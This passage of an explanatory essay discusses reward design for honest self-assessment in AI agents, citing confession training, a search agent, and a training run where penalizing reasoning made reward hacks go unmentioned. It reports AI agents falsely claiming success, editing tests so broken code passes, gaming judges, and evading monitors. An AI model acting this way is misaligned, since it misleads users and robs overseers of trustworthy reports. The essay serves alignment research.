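A developer may want a more cautious agent, since a false claim of success usually does more harm than an unnecessary warning. If the agent earns *g* for recognizing right work and *h* for recognizing wrong work, claiming success gives the higher expected reward only when *p*, the probability that the work is right, is above *h* / (*g* + *h*). Making *h* four times as large as *g* raises this threshold to 80%. But an admitted failure should still earn much less in total than a success, or the agent will have little reason to solve the problem.

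This reward also helps in groups where every attempt fails. Suppose an agent fails to fix the date bug in all eight runs, admitting failure in four and claiming success in the other four. Under an outcome reward, every advantage is zero. With the rewards in the table, the advantage is +1 for each admission and −1 for each false claim.

When some attempts succeed, training can discourage runs that end in an honest admission of failure, though less strongly than runs that end in a false claim. With four successes, two admitted failures and two false claims, the advantages are about +0.98, −0.71 and −1.25 respectively.

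All these rewards depend on the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a flaw, a model that points it out earns 0.76 instead of 1. Likewise, if the grader contained only the 1994 test, a coding agent would lose reward for correctly reporting that its boundary of 50 was wrong.

With extensive computing power to write, check and revise many proofs, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

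In another test, the model worked on each problem in 32 separate threads and scored its own proofs. The proofs it scored highest were much better than average, so its scores were informative. But these experiments don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward, because Shao and colleagues didn't compare the model with one trained without that reward.

### An agent that judges its search results

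Unlike a model writing mathematical proofs, an agent with tools also has to judge what those tools return. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures using web search. One question was how long the eggs of a pictured bird take to hatch. The agent had to identify the bird, look up the answer and ignore irrelevant pages.

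After each search, the agent marks every result as useful or useless. During training, GPT-5 saw the correct answer and labeled the same results, and the agent earned more when its marks agreed with those labels. GPT-5 is no longer needed once training ends. The reward was:

reward = 0.9 × answer score × search score + 0.1 × format score

The search score is the product of four factors. They measure whether the agent avoided needless searches, whether it wrote enough different queries, and how well it judged the queries and the results.

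The answer score multiplies the search score, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, however well the agent judged its evidence. Sathish and colleagues chose multiplication because models had exploited rewards that added the parts, collecting partial credit for wrong answers. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, by contrast, gives some credit for recognizing a failure.

Training exposed other loopholes in the reward. When the reward included the score for queries but no penalty for needless searches, the agent searched on almost every question. When a language model judged the answers during training, the agent began to write longer replies that hedged or offered several answers. The final version of the reward therefore required an exact match with the correct answer.

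On the main test, accuracy rose to 65.3%, compared with 56.4% for an agent trained with a simpler reward. The agent searched on 61.4% of questions, down from 80.3%. The judging rewards probably contributed to the gain, since a version trained only to avoid needless searches reached 59.9%.

The agent was still a lenient judge. It accepted 1,495 of the 2,557 search results that GPT-5 judged useless, and rejected only 82 of the 2,933 that GPT-5 judged useful. Overall, it agreed with GPT-5 on 71.3% of the 5,490 results, compared with the 53.4% agreement it would have reached by marking every result as useful.

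This is evidence that an agent can learn to judge what a tool returns. It doesn't show that an agent can learn to judge its finished work, because the agent never gave a verdict on its own answer.

### What a coding agent would gain from a test

No experiment described here rewards a coding agent for judging its own code accurately. The payoff table gives some idea of what such a reward would encourage.

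Suppose an agent's fixes are right 70% of the time, and a check catches 60% of wrong fixes and raises a false alarm on 10% of right ones. If the agent always claims success without checking, 70% of its verdicts are correct. If it follows the check, 81% are correct (out of every 100 fixes, 63 right ones pass and 18 wrong ones fail). If each correct verdict earns a reward of 0.24, following the check adds about 0.026 to the average reward.

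Repairs would increase the reward more. Each repair turns an admitted failure, which scores 0.24, into a success, which scores 1. If the agent fixes half of the mistakes it catches, it gains about another 0.07.

The incentive to run the check disappears when the agent is already very reliable. If 95% of its fixes are right, always claiming success gives correct verdicts 95% of the time, while trusting this check gives them only 88.5% of the time. A developer could restore the incentive by including more tasks that the agent often gets wrong, much as Chen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers.

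### Rewarding honest reports separately

OpenAI researchers took a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After the model gives its main answer, they ask it for a confession, a separate report on whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't change the reward for the main answer, and the model loses nothing by admitting that it broke a rule.

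Keeping the rewards apart matters because a model may have earned the task reward by cheating. Suppose a coding agent edits a test so that its broken code passes, and the edit fools the grader. If confessing reduced the task reward, the agent would have a reason to hide the edit. With separate rewards, it can keep the task reward and earn another for admitting the edit.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to bring out bad behavior, such as making up facts and cheating on tasks. When the model hid something in its main answer, it often admitted it in the confession. Training modestly improved its honesty. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

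That percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 10% of cases, for example, a rate of 4.4% would mean it hid nearly half of its misbehavior.

Confessions also don't prevent misbehavior, because the model keeps any reward it got by cheating. And they can report only what the model knows. They could expose many overclaims, because an agent that falsely claims to have run the tests can look back at its trajectory and admit that it didn't. But an agent that misread the date standard and believes its fix is right would have to run a better check to discover the mistake before it could confess it.

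### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Rewards for honesty can backfire if they also change what a model writes while it reasons. Developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, the reasoning may include a plan to make a test pass without fixing the bug.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

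During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. A developer who looked only at the reasoning in the first run would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

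A developer can compare an agent's final verdict on its work with the grader's result and reward the agent when the verdict is accurate. But penalizing the agent for expressing doubts or considering a shortcut in its reasoning could teach it to leave those thoughts out, and developers would lose one of their best ways to find out why it skipped a check.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that leaving an agent's reasoning ungraded may not prevent motivated reasoning, in which the agent finds arguments for whichever action earns more reward. The paper analyzes agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more on average, training can favor agents that treat the rule as an obstacle to get around and find arguments for breaking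 it.

False success claims fit the same analysis. Suppose a false claim earns 1 if the judge believes it and loses *P* if the judge catches it, while an honest admission earns 0. If the judge catches a share *d* of false claims, lying pays when:

1 − *d* > *dP*, or *d* < 1 / (1 + *P*)

To remove the agent's incentive to lie, the judge has to catch at least half of the false claims if the penalty is 1, or at least a fifth if the penalty is 4. A larger penalty therefore helps, but Baum warns that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers *d*. Judges that accept confident closing messages as true would be especially easy to fool.

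Baum's argument is theoretical. It also raises a problem for separate honesty training. An agent that can tell this training apart from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only when it recognizes the training. It might then confess accurately when asked, but still tell a user that untested code works.
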